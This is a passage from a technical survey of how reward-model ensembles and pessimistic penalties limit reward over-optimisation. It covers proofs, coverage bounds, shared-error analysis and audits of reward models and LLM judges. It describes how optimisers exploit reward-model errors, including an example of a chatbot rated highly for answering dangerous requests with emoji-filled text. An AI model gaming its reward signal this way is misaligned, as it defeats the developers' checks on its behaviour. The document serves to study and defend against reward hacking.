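Uncertainty alone does not justify either sign. The ordinary training objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over $p$ amounts to using the mean reward. The optimistic formula requires the exponential chance of success, and the pessimistic one requires a reason to plan for an adversary, such as ambiguity aversion or an expectation that an optimizer will find the reward model's errors.

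### Estimating the spread from a few members

Most reward-model ensembles have between three and ten members, which is not many for estimating a variance. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the estimate $s^2$ has a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{k-1}}$$

This is about 71 percent for five members and 47 percent for ten. Reducing it to 10 percent would take 201 members. With five members, the variance penalties for two equally uncertain responses will differ by a factor of more than six about one time in ten.

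The standard deviation is less erratic, but its expected size can depend on the number of members, as *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out for the version that divides by $k$. For normally distributed scores, that version averages only 56 percent of the true standard deviation with two members, 84 percent with five and 92 percent with ten. A $\kappa$ tuned for a small ensemble will therefore be too large for a bigger one.

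When scores are lopsided, a small ensemble may include none of the models that give the low score. Suppose the ten models in the example are typical of all the models that training could have produced, so that a fifth of those would score the unusual response 1. An ensemble of five then has a 33 percent chance of containing none of them, in which case all five members would give the response a 9, and so would every rule in this section. An optimizer makes this problem worse. If it can choose among many responses of this kind, and the members' errors are independent from one response to the next, it will pick one that all the members score highly. The optimizer's curse therefore applies to the penalty as well as to the mean.

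Hahami and colleagues recommend the Gaussian form for small ensembles, since it is hard to estimate more than the mean and variance of a distribution from a few members. They also show that the exact formula, calculated from a finite sample, is too lenient on average. Both points are fair, but the table above shows the risk of using the Gaussian form. When $\beta$ is small, it multiplies any error in the variance by a large number, whereas the exact formula cannot fall below the lowest score that any member gave.

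### Giving the scores a common zero and unit

So far we have assumed that the models' scores share a zero and a unit. The Bradley-Terry fit doesn't ensure a common zero, and without one, the models' scores can match or differ by accident. Suppose two models both score response A 6, and they score response B 9 and 5. Taking the minimum ranks A above B, by 6 to 5. If the second model's scores for this prompt all rise by 4, A gets 6 and 10 while B gets 9 and 9. The minimum now ranks B above A, by 9 to 6, and so does a variance penalty of any size. Eisenstein and colleagues write that the minimum and the median are meaningless if the constants added to the models' scores differ.

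Their remedy is to add a small term to the training loss,

$$\eta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\big(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)^2\big]$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The term pulls the midpoint of each pair toward zero, which settles the constant. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial but often overlooked, and notes that without it the standard deviation can be large for no good reason. The term only acts on the training prompts, though, and on an unfamiliar prompt nothing forces the models' constants to match. Models trained on ratings of single outputs, such as a label for whether a text is toxic, don't have this freedom and need no such correction.

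Independently trained judges can differ in their unit as well as their zero. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) rescales each judge's score $s_j$ to

$$r_j = \frac{s_j - \mu_j}{\tau_j}$$

and takes the constants $\mu_j$ and $\tau_j$ from a calibration set that plays no part in training, search or final evaluation. Replacing the scores with ranks would not be enough to justify adding them up. Three answers with scores of 9, 8.9 and 1 have the same ranks as three with 9, 1.1 and 1, so the ranks lose exactly the information that an average needs. If equal steps in a judge's raw scores don't mean equal steps in quality, the paper recommends learning a conversion to a common target, for example with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases. None of this removes an error that varies from response to response, such as a tendency of every judge to overrate long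 answers.

*DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among sampled responses, normalizes scores separately for each prompt. It subtracts each scorer's mean over the candidate responses and divides by that scorer's standard deviation. This suits best-of-n, where all the candidates are available before scoring, but not a reinforcement-learning system that scores responses one at a time. The normalization also caps extreme scores. With ten candidates and one score for each, no candidate can end up more than 2.85 standard deviations above the mean, however high its raw score. That would have limited the influence of the model in Steiner's example that rated a meal 1,000. However, a scorer whose scores barely differ between candidates counts as much as one whose scores differ widely, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies small differences.

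## Proofs that pessimism limits the damage from wrong reward estimates

A pessimistic rule lowers the scores of doubtful answers, but whether this protects the optimizer depends on how the lowered scores relate to the true reward. Most proofs in this area rest on one short argument about that relation. The argument applies to any pessimistic score, whether or not it comes from an ensemble.

### The lower-bound argument

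Let $r$ be the true reward and $\tilde r$ a pessimistic estimate of it. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true reward of a policy's answers and $\tilde J(\pi)$ for their average pessimistic score. An optimizer finds the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $\tilde J$. Suppose that $\tilde r$ never exceeds $r$ on any answer. Then for any rival policy $\pi$,

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tilde J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tilde J(\pi) \;=\; J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r-\tilde r\,]$$

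The first step holds because the estimate never exceeds the truth, and the second because $\hat\pi$ has the highest pessimistic score. The last step only rewrites $\tilde J(\pi)$. Rearranging gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r-\tilde r\,]$$

The chosen policy falls short of the rival by at most the estimate's average error on the rival's answers. The proof also holds if both $J$ and $\tilde J$ include the same KL penalty.

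An ordinary estimate $\hat r$ can be too high as well as too low, so the first step fails. The same reasoning then gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r-\hat r\,] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\,\hat r-r\,]$$

The second term is how much the estimate overrates the answers the optimizer picked. Because of the optimizer's curse, this term can be large even if the errors average zero over all answers.

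Suppose there are three possible answers, and the penalty on each is at least as large as the error in its estimate.

| Answer | True reward | Estimate | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Rare and good | 8 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Rare and overrated | 2 | 9 | 8 | 1 |

Maximizing the estimate selects the overrated answer, which is 6 points worse than the best answer. Maximizing the pessimistic score selects the familiar answer, which is 2 points worse. This loss is within the bound of 4, the gap between the best answer's true reward and its pessimistic score.

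The assumption can fail slightly without much harm. If $\tilde r$ exceeds the true reward on some answers by at most $\eta$, the bound grows by $\eta$. But a single answer that $\tilde r$ overrates by 10 points can add 10 points to the loss, because the optimizer may find that answer and give it every time.

### What the data have to cover

The bound depends on errors in the rival's answers, whereas developers usually know only the average error on the training data. Coverage connects the two. If $\mu$ is the distribution of answers in the data, the usual measure for a policy $\pi$ is

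$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right]$$

A policy that gives answers in the same proportions as the data has $C^\pi = 1$, and higher values mean worse coverage. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r-\tilde r\,] \;\le\; \sqrt{C^{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(r-\tilde r)^2\big]}$$

If a rival always gives one answer that makes up 1 percent of the data, its $C^\pi$ is 100. A typical error of 0.1 on the data then allows a loss of up to 1 against that rival. If the answer makes up one millionth of the data, the bound rises to 100, which is uninformative when rewards run from 0 to 10.

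A pessimistic optimizer therefore does about as well as the best policy that the data cover, even if they cover other policies badly. Ordinary maximization also needs the data to cover $\hat\pi$, the policy it finds. Since $\hat\pi$ isn't known in advance, guarantees for ordinary maximization generally require data that cover every policy it could choose.

### Learning to act from fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns to act from a fixed dataset and can't try anything out. One approach is to learn a model of how the world responds to actions and then train a policy inside that model. The policy may exploit the model's mistakes, as a language model may exploit a reward model's. To prevent this, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$:

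$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Their theorem assumes that $u(s,a)$ is at least the distance between the predicted and the true distribution of the next state, for every state and action. It also needs a $\lambda$ large enough to convert that distance into lost future reward. The total reward in the penalized model then never exceeds the true total, and the lower-bound argument gives

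$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,U(\pi)$$

for every rival $\pi$, where $U(\pi)$ adds up the values of $u$ along the rival's path through the model, counting later steps for less. The factor of 2 appears because the model may already underrate the rival by as much as the penalty, which then lowers its score again.

The theoretical penalty can be severe. If each step's reward is at most 1 and each later step counts for 1 percent less than the one before, the standard choice of $\lambda$ is 99. An error estimate of 0.01 then subtracts 0.99 from the reward. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues trained an ensemble of world models and set $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any member predicted for the outcome. They chose $\lambda$ by hand and acknowledge that this $u$ has no theoretical guarantee. This $u$ also doesn't measure disagreement between members, since each member estimates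 its own uncertainty.

The experiments do show that a pessimistic policy can go beyond the behavior in its data. Given recordings of a simulated cheetah running, the method learned to make it jump as it ran. Its average total reward was 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded run on the same task. The penalty depends on the model's estimated error, so the policy can still use unfamiliar behavior that the model seems to predict well.

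Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, construct a penalty that is provably large enough in one class of problems. They first split a policy's loss into errors on the optimal policy's choices and errors on the learned policy's choices. They call the second kind of error spurious correlation, because the same data determine both the errors and the choices.

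Suppose one action has an average reward of 1 and the data include 100 trials of it. Twenty other actions have an average reward of 0, with one trial each, and every trial has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. One of these twenty has the highest observed average about 97 percent of the time. A pessimistic estimate subtracts 3 divided by the square root of the number of trials from each observed average. This lowers the estimate for the good action by 0.3 and for each of the others by 3, so one of the twenty ranks first only about 0.2 percent of the time.

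The theorem of Jin and colleagues needs a penalty $\Gamma$ that, with high probability, is at least the size of the estimation error for every state and action at once. The loss against the optimal policy is then at most twice the total $\Gamma$ along that policy's path. When rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features $\phi$, they prove that

$$\Gamma = b\,\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi}, \qquad \Lambda = I + \sum_{\text{data}} \phi\,\phi^{\top}$$

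is large enough for a suitable constant $b$. If the features only record which action someone took, this is $b/\sqrt{N+1}$ for an action with $N$ trials. With many features, the penalty is large for combinations that the data rarely contain. Systems that can explore often add the same quantity to the reward, to attract them to unfamiliar actions.

If the data cover the optimal policy, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of recorded episodes. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can do better in the worst case, except by factors that depend on the number of features and the episode length.

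### Learning from human comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, extend this to preferences. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Fitting the weights to $n$ comparisons by maximum likelihood, the standard method, gives an error that shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, but only when measured along the feature directions in which the compared answers differ.

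If the data cover good answers, a policy that maximizes a pessimistic version of the fitted reward has a loss that also shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$. Under the same conditions, maximizing the fitted reward itself has an expected loss of at least 0.1 in some cases, however many comparisons people make.

More data can fail to help. Suppose A is the best of three answers, A, B and C, and is one point better than C. The data compare A with B thousands of times and A with C once. By the Bradley-Terry formula, C has a 27 percent chance of winning that one comparison. If it wins, raising C's score always makes the data more probable, so the fit gives C the highest score allowed and the optimizer picks it. The expected loss is about 0.27, and further comparisons of A with B won't reduce it. A pessimistic estimate subtracts a large penalty from C's score because C appears in only one comparison.

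The main restriction is that the features are fixed. Zhu and colleagues treat a language model's internal representation as given and fit only the last layer, but developers often adjust the whole network. When they do, a penalty based on fixed features no longer measures how uncertain the fitted reward is.

### Best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, take the reward model as given and ask what any method can achieve with it. They let $\varepsilon^2$ be its mean squared error on answers from the starting policy, and they measure coverage relative to that policy. For any selection method and any coverage value $C$ of at least 16 that some policy reaches, they show that there is a case in which the method falls short of a rival with coverage no worse than $C$ by at least

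$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With a typical error of 0.1 and $C = 100$, that is 0.25. More computation can't remove this loss, because the reward model lacks the information needed to avoid it.

Best-of-$n$ can come close to this limit or do much worse, depending on $n$. It makes an answer at most $n$ times as likely as the starting policy does, so its own coverage value is at most $n$. The estimated reward of its selections can therefore exceed their true reward by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ on average. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 1 point at $n = 100$ and 10 points at $n = 10{,}000$. But to match a good rival, $n$ has to be about as large as the largest factor by which the rival raises any answer's probability. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal when this factor is not too large. When $C$ limits the increase in probability only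 on average, best-of-$n$ has no equally tight guarantee. They also prove that its performance degrades once $n$ passes a threshold.

Their own method, InferenceTimePessimism, penalizes poor coverage directly. In simplified form, it looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - c\,C^{\pi}$$

for some positive number $c$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the reward model overrates a policy by at most $\sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon^2}$, which is never more than $c\,C^\pi + \varepsilon^2/(4c)$. Subtracting this amount from the policy's average score therefore gives a lower bound on its true reward, and the term $\varepsilon^2/(4c)$ is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the choice. With the best $c$, the lower-bound argument limits the loss against a rival with coverage $C$ to $2\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, within a factor of eight of the unavoidable loss. Huang and colleagues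 apply the penalty by accepting or rejecting sampled answers, without retraining the language model, and prove that drawing more samples doesn't make the result worse.

A KL penalty doesn't offer the same protection. Suppose a policy moves 1 percent of its probability to an answer that the starting policy gives once in a million times. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, but $C^\pi$ rises from 1 to about 101.

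This type of pessimism needs no ensemble, but it treats equally rare answers alike, whether or not the reward model is right about them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call it overly conservative in practice for this reason. They instead subtract an uncertainty estimate from each answer's score. The estimate is the error a second network makes when predicting the reward model's internal representation of the answer. This network is trained on typical answers, so a large error suggests an unusual one. They prove that, for a linear reward and under conditions they describe as somewhat strong, choosing the answer with the highest penalized score beats ordinary best-of-$n$ by an amount that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log n}$. As in the other proofs, their reasoning requires that the penalized score not exceed the true reward.

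### A theorem for the minimum over an ensemble

Huang and colleagues' guarantee requires access to the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. Developers often lack this access, for example when they train a small model on answers from larger proprietary models. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement by taking a minimum over an ensemble. They also point out that penalties like those of Jin and Zhu offer little guidance for modern language models.

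Their method, PEPO, divides the comparisons into $k$ separate parts and fits one policy directly to each. Each policy implies a reward for every answer, and PEPO combines these by taking the lowest. In the theoretical version, each member also counts two extra losses against an answer, so an answer with three wins in four comparisons counts as having three in six. For any pair of answers, the chance that every member overestimates how often the first beats the second is then at most

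$$e^{-2k/7}$$

This is 24 percent for five members and 6 percent for ten. The proof needs the estimate to be low enough for every prompt and every pair of answers at once. With $P$ prompts, $A$ possible answers and a permitted failure probability of $\delta$, it therefore uses

$$k \;\ge\; \tfrac{7}{2}\,\log\left(\frac{P A^2}{\delta}\right)$$

For 1,000 prompts, 100 answers and a 5 percent chance of failure, the ensemble needs 67 members. Given enough members, PEPO's loss against any rival policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, and not on any other policies. The loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ with the number of comparisons $N$. Adding more members than required makes the bound worse, because each is trained on a smaller share of the data.

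The theorem applies only to the tabular setting, where the learner treats every prompt and answer as a separate entry in a table. Its bound on the loss grows in proportion to $A$, the number of possible answers, which is astronomical for a language model. Barla and colleagues describe going beyond this setting as the most important open problem. The tabular setting also leaves out the errors that matter most for reward models. Neural networks generalize from one answer to another, so the members of an ensemble can share an error, such as overrating length, even if each has seen different comparisons. Tabular members don't generalize this way, so their errors come mainly from chance in their own comparisons, and using separate data makes those errors independent.

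In the language-model experiments, two or three ensemble members were enough to stop the decline that the ordinary direct method showed after a few passes through the data. This is encouraging for the method but doesn't test the theorem, because the experiments used far fewer members than the formula requires, replaced the extra losses with a constant, and, for the main comparisons, took the minimum separately for each word-piece.

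### Why low training error is not enough

Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) examine when a developer can safely avoid pessimism by training the reward model until its error is very small. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below a chosen limit leads to a policy with low regret. Regret is the loss relative to the best policy, scaled so that the worst policy has a regret of 1.

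If the data give every possible answer some probability, a small enough error does guarantee low regret. But the error may have to be minute. With one prompt and one answer to choose, the guarantee requires an average error below

$$\frac{\mu_{\min}\times \text{regret limit}}{\sqrt 2}$$

as a fraction of the reward's range, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest answer. If that answer has a probability of one in a million and the regret must stay below 0.1, the error has to be below 0.00000007. The group proves that this formula can't be improved by more than a factor of $\sqrt 2$.

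For a fixed error limit, many data distributions are unsafe. Suppose a bad policy gives only answers whose total probability in the data is below the limit. A reward model could give these answers the top score and be correct everywhere else, which would keep its average error under the limit. The optimizer would then choose the bad policy. Fluri's example is a chatbot that answers dangerous requests but replaces every space with a cat emoji. Such answers will rarely appear in the training data, so a reward model that rates them highly can still have a low training error.

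There may be no choice of data that prevents this. If the error limit is 1 percent and there are at least 100 harmful styles of answer that don't overlap, they can't each make up more than 1 percent of the data, so at least one is rare enough that the reward estimate can be wrong about it and still stay within the limit. Penalizing departures from a reference policy doesn't rule out the problem either. The group proves that, for any fixed penalty of this kind, a data distribution is still unsafe if it makes the answers of a worst policy rare enough.

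These results don't contradict the theorems on pessimism, which also assume that the penalty is valid. A valid penalty would have to be large on the emoji answers, and low training error doesn't ensure that. The result is also a worst case, because Fluri and colleagues call a distribution unsafe if even one bad reward model fits it. They don't estimate how likely training is to produce such a model, or how much of the misbehavior seen in practice such models cause.

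### An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

The guarantees above concern average reward. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove one about events that have never happened before. Their agent is an idealized one, with unlimited computing power and a list of world models that each predict observations and rewards. It starts with a prior probability for each model and updates these by Bayes' rule. At every step it does the following:

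1. It keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their total probability passes a threshold such as 0.99.
2. It rates each policy by the lowest expected future reward that any of these models gives it, and finds the policy with the highest rating.
3. It compares this rating with an estimate of what a mentor, such as a human, would achieve. If the mentor looks sufficiently better, it lets the mentor act and learns from what happens.

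The mentor is necessary because a pessimistic agent has little reason to explore. Cohen and Hutter prove that if the true world model is on the list, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero.

They also prove that, with a high enough threshold, the agent will probably never cause an unprecedented event, even if the designers don't know which event to worry about. This requires the list to contain certain disastrous variants of its models. A variant makes the same predictions as the original until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever, so no observation before the event can distinguish the two. As long as the variant remains among the plausible models, the worst-case prediction for causing the event is terrible.

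Setting the threshold is harder. Suppose the disastrous variant of the true model has a prior probability of one in a million, and the designers accept a 1 percent chance of failure. Under Bayes' rule, the true model's probability has at most a 1 percent chance of ever falling below a hundredth of its starting value. Before the event, the variant's probability changes in proportion to the true model's, so it has at most a 1 percent chance of falling below one in 100 million. A threshold of 0.99999999 is therefore high enough to keep the variant at the accepted level of risk. But the agent also has to keep every other model with a probability above one in 100 million, including any that predict disaster from some harmless new action. Designers also can't calculate the right threshold, because they don't know which model is true or the prior probabilities of its variants.

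Armstrong similarly argues that it isn't clear how conservative such methods are, and that they are hard to calibrate usefully. He proposes tying caution to splintering, which gives caution a definite trigger, but someone still has to decide how much splintering should trigger it.

### When the minimum is a lower bound

An ensemble's minimum provides one guarantee that needs no assumption about a true reward. The minimum never exceeds any member's own score, so each member $r_m$ can take the place of the true reward in the lower-bound argument. Judged by that member, the policy that maximizes the minimum falls short of a rival $\pi$ by at most

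$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_m - \min_i r_i\,\big]$$

This is zero if the rival policy gives only answers on which all the members agree. Every member therefore scores the optimized policy at least as high as any policy that gives only such answers. This fits Steiner's view that several models of a person can be reasonable without any being true, as long as their scores share a scale.

A guarantee about the true reward also depends on the condition behind worst-case aggregation, that on every input at least one member of the ensemble doesn't overestimate. Suppose five members each overestimate on half of inputs, independently of one another. All five then overestimate on $1/2^5$ of inputs, or about 3 percent. That may be acceptable for a random input, but an optimizer favors inputs with high estimates. Among 1,000 candidate answers, about 31 would have a minimum estimate above their true reward,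 which gives them an advantage in the search. With fifteen independent members, there would be a more than 95 percent chance that none of the 1,000 does. The harm from a failure depends on the size of the overestimate, since a minimum that is too high by 0.1 can add at most 0.1 to the loss.

Adding members helps much less if they share errors. Suppose each member overestimates the reward on half of all inputs. On 10 percent of inputs, all the members overrate the answer for the same reason, such as its length, and on the rest their errors are independent. Five members then all overestimate on about 12 percent of inputs, compared with 3 percent if their errors were fully independent. Even with 100 members, the figure is 10 percent. A variance penalty does no better on the shared errors if the members all give the same inflated score, because the penalty is then zero.

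## What disagreement between models can and cannot detect

Pessimistic rules can't correct errors that all members of an ensemble share, so how well these rules protect an optimizer depends on where the errors come from.

### Why models that fit the same data diverge

The points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) lie on the straight line $f(x) = x$. They also lie on every curve of the form

$$f_c(x) = x + c\,(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

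because the added term is zero at all three. With $c = 0.01$, the curve stays within 0.004 of the line everywhere between 1 and 3, but at $x = 10$ it has reached 15.04, while the line is at 10. An ensemble of such curves with different values of $c$ agrees near the data and spreads out away from them, so its spread is a good warning.

The warning depends on $c$ varying. A fitting method that always returned the simplest curve would produce the straight line every time, so every model in the ensemble would make the same prediction at $x = 10$, whatever the true value there.

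Reward models fall somewhere between these cases. Different random seeds make the members differ, but the members usually start from the same pretrained language model, so they inherit the same representation of text. They often share an architecture, and so may extrapolate alike. They also share training data, including its mistakes. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes a summarization project that collected 60,000 human comparisons and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. The project's researchers thought that labelers short of time had preferred copied sentences because they were quick to check for accuracy. Any number of reward models trained on those labels could have learned the same preference.

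Gleave and Irving suspect that keeping ensemble members close to a pretrained model reduces the number of comparisons needed but leaves the members too similar for their disagreement to measure uncertainty well. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles whose members differ in their pretraining seed generalize better, though all members still share some failures.

### Shared and individual error

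In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab work out what disagreement measures. In the simplest version, member $i$'s score for an answer $y$ is

$$r_i(y) = r(y) + c(y) + u_i(y)$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $c$ is an error that all members share, and $u_i$ is an error of member $i$ alone. Assume that the scores have a common scale, that the errors average zero over the candidate answers to a prompt, and that the individual errors are independent of each other and of $c$, with equal variances. For $k$ members, the error of the mean score has variance

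$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{k}$$

while the members' sample variance $s^2$ is on average just $\mathrm{Var}(u)$. The shared error is missing from $s^2$ because subtracting the mean from each score cancels everything the scores have in common. Averaging therefore reduces exactly the error that disagreement measures, and leaves the other one alone.

Members of an ensemble can disagree widely even when their mean is accurate. If 100 members have individual errors with a variance of 4 and no shared error, their mean has an error variance of only 0.04. Disagreement does show that some members are wrong. If two members' scores for the same answer differ by 4 points, at least one of them is wrong by 2 or more. Agreement sets no such minimum, and it sets no maximum either, because members that agree closely can all share an error of any size.

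The harmful shared errors are those that vary between answers to the same prompt, such as a bonus for longer answers, because an error that is the same for every answer cancels out when the answers are compared.

### Why the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the members' scores can recover the shared error without further assumptions. Take any function $h(y)$ that averages zero over the candidate answers. Suppose the true reward is really $r + h$ and the shared error is really $c - h$. Every member's score is then

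$$(r + h) + (c - h) + u_i = r + c + u_i$$

which is the score it had before. The function $h$ has moved from "error" to "quality" without changing anything that a developer can observe.

For example, suppose a prompt has two candidate answers, and every member of the ensemble gives the short one 5 and the long one 7. These scores may equal the true rewards. Or the true reward may be 6 for both answers, in which case every member underrates the short one and overrates the long one by a point. The mean, the minimum, the variance and the correlations between members are the same in both cases.

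Separating the two cases requires either an outside measurement of quality or an assumption about the form of shared errors. CARE, one method that Afrin and Shihab tested, assumes that the scores are produced by an underlying quality and some common confounding factors, and it can recover the quality if that assumption is right.

Steiner's account has no true reward to compare the members with, but a similar problem arises if the developer leaves a reasonable model of the person out of the ensemble. That model can take the place of $r$, and the included members' scores don't determine the scores it would give. Agreement therefore marks a domain of validity only if the members fairly represent the reasonable models.

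The proof shows that disagreement between models is not guaranteed to reveal an error they share, but it might still be a useful sign of one. Shared and individual errors could both grow on answers far from the training data, in which case the models would tend to disagree more where their shared error is large. Only measurement can show how often this happens.

### What correlated errors do to a search

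Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one member's error, and $\rho$ the correlation between two members' errors, which here is the fraction of the variance that is shared. The error variance of the mean is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\right)$$

and the same variance would result from averaging

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent members. This effective number comes from survey statistics, where respondents who resemble each other also carry less information than their number suggests.

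To connect it with optimization, Afrin and Shihab bound how far the winner of a best-of-$n$ search is overstated. Let $z_j$ be the error of the mean score on candidate $j$, with variance $v$, and assume that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. For any positive $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j z_j\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_j}\big] \;\le\; \frac{\log n}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

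The right-hand side is lowest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log n / v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log n}$. The winner's error cannot exceed the largest error among the candidates, so the bound covers the winner too. For ten members and 100 candidates:

| | No correlation | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of members | 10 | 1.8 |
| Error variance of the mean | $0.10\,\sigma^2$ | $0.55\,\sigma^2$ |
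| Average disagreement, $s^2$ | $\sigma^2$ | $0.5\,\sigma^2$ |
| Bound on the winner's overstatement | $0.96\,\sigma$ | $2.25\,\sigma$ |

If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of members would be equivalent to two independent ones, and the bound would fall only to $2.15\,\sigma$. These members also disagree half as much as members with independent errors, so a developer who judged the two ensembles by internal agreement would wrongly trust the correlated one more.

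The bounds are loose. If the true rewards and the errors are independent and normally distributed, both with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner's average overstatement is about $1.1\,\sigma$ when the errors are correlated and $0.24\,\sigma$ when they are uncorrelated. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations of 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates, the average overstatement never exceeded 56 percent of the bound.

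The assumption about tails is essential. Suppose individual errors have a standard deviation of 1, and on one answer in a thousand all ten members overrate the answer by 10 points. The correlation is then only about 0.09, and the ten members appear to be worth 5.5 independent ones. For a search over 1,000 candidates, the formula gives a bound of about 1.7 points. But there is a 63 percent chance that the candidates include at least one overrated answer, and the search will then usually choose one. A low average correlation doesn't rule out rare failures that all members share, and a strong optimizer finds those failures.

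The bound also holds only if the errors still average zero on whatever the search proposes. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that react to earlier scores, provided this condition still holds. They acknowledge that the condition can fail when a policy trains against the ensemble and moves to new kinds of answers.

### A noisy quality check looks like shared error

Since the scores alone can't reveal a shared error, researchers compare them with an outside measure of quality, often a stronger reward model. But noise in that measure can make independent errors look correlated. Suppose ten members have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the outside measure has independent noise with a variance of 1. Subtracting the measure from each member's score adds the same noise to all ten apparent errors. Each apparent error then has a variance of 2, and any two have a covariance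 of 1, so their apparent correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, the ten members appear equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones.

Afrin and Shihab prove the general result that noise of variance $\tau^2$ in the check adds $\tau^2$ to every variance and covariance but doesn't change the disagreement. The noise has the same effect as an error shared by every member. A second check can remove this effect if its noise is independent of the first one's. The developer multiplies each error measured against one check by an error measured against the other, and the noise averages out. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625 and a noise variance of 1, one check gave an estimate of 1.626, and two gave 0.623.

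Finding two independent checks is harder. The paper compared two reward models from different families, Llama and Mistral. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one must be a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts. A check can also make the ensemble look better than it is. If both overrate long answers, that error cancels when the developer subtracts the scores.

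### Audits of real reward models

In one audit, Afrin and Shihab used five reward models from three families. Two small language models generated the answers, and a Llama reward model outside the ensemble served as the quality check. Four ensemble members were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. When the ensemble chose the best of 32 candidates, going from one member to four reduced the amount by which the winner's score overstated its quality from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The winner's shortfall in quality relative to the best candidate fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. Noise in the Llama model may account for part of the apparent correlation between members. The audit also tested only one ensemble of four, so it can't separate the effect of adding members from the effect of the particular members chosen.

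Another audit avoided both problems. It used grade-school math problems, whose answers can be checked exactly, and tried all 31 ensembles that can be formed from the five models. The five-member average picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did on average (95 percent interval, 0.3 to 5.8). It also overstated the quality of the answer it picked by a smaller amount.

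The choice of aggregation rule made almost no difference to correctness. On the 120 test problems, with 32 candidates each, the mean picked a correct answer 12 times, and the minimum and an uncertainty penalty each picked one 13 times. About 44 of the problems had a correct candidate. But the language model solved only 3 percent of items, so the test could have missed a real difference between the rules. It also covers only one kind of task.

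The paper also develops a statistical certificate that bounds the winner's overstatement without assuming normal tails. The certificate was valid but uninformative in all 855 cases tried, because the error in estimating the variance from 80 pairs of answers was much larger than the variance. A useful certificate would have required about 100,000 pairs.

### Shared errors among language-model judges

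Larger measurements exist for language models prompted to judge which of two answers is better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) counted a judge as wrong when its choice differed from the reference label. The figures below are for the same 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. The ten open-weight judges are five models, each used with two prompts.

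| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

The effective number of independent votes doesn't indicate which group of judges to believe. The ten open-weight judges are worth more independent votes than the three frontier models, but they are wrong far more often. Correlation can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable.

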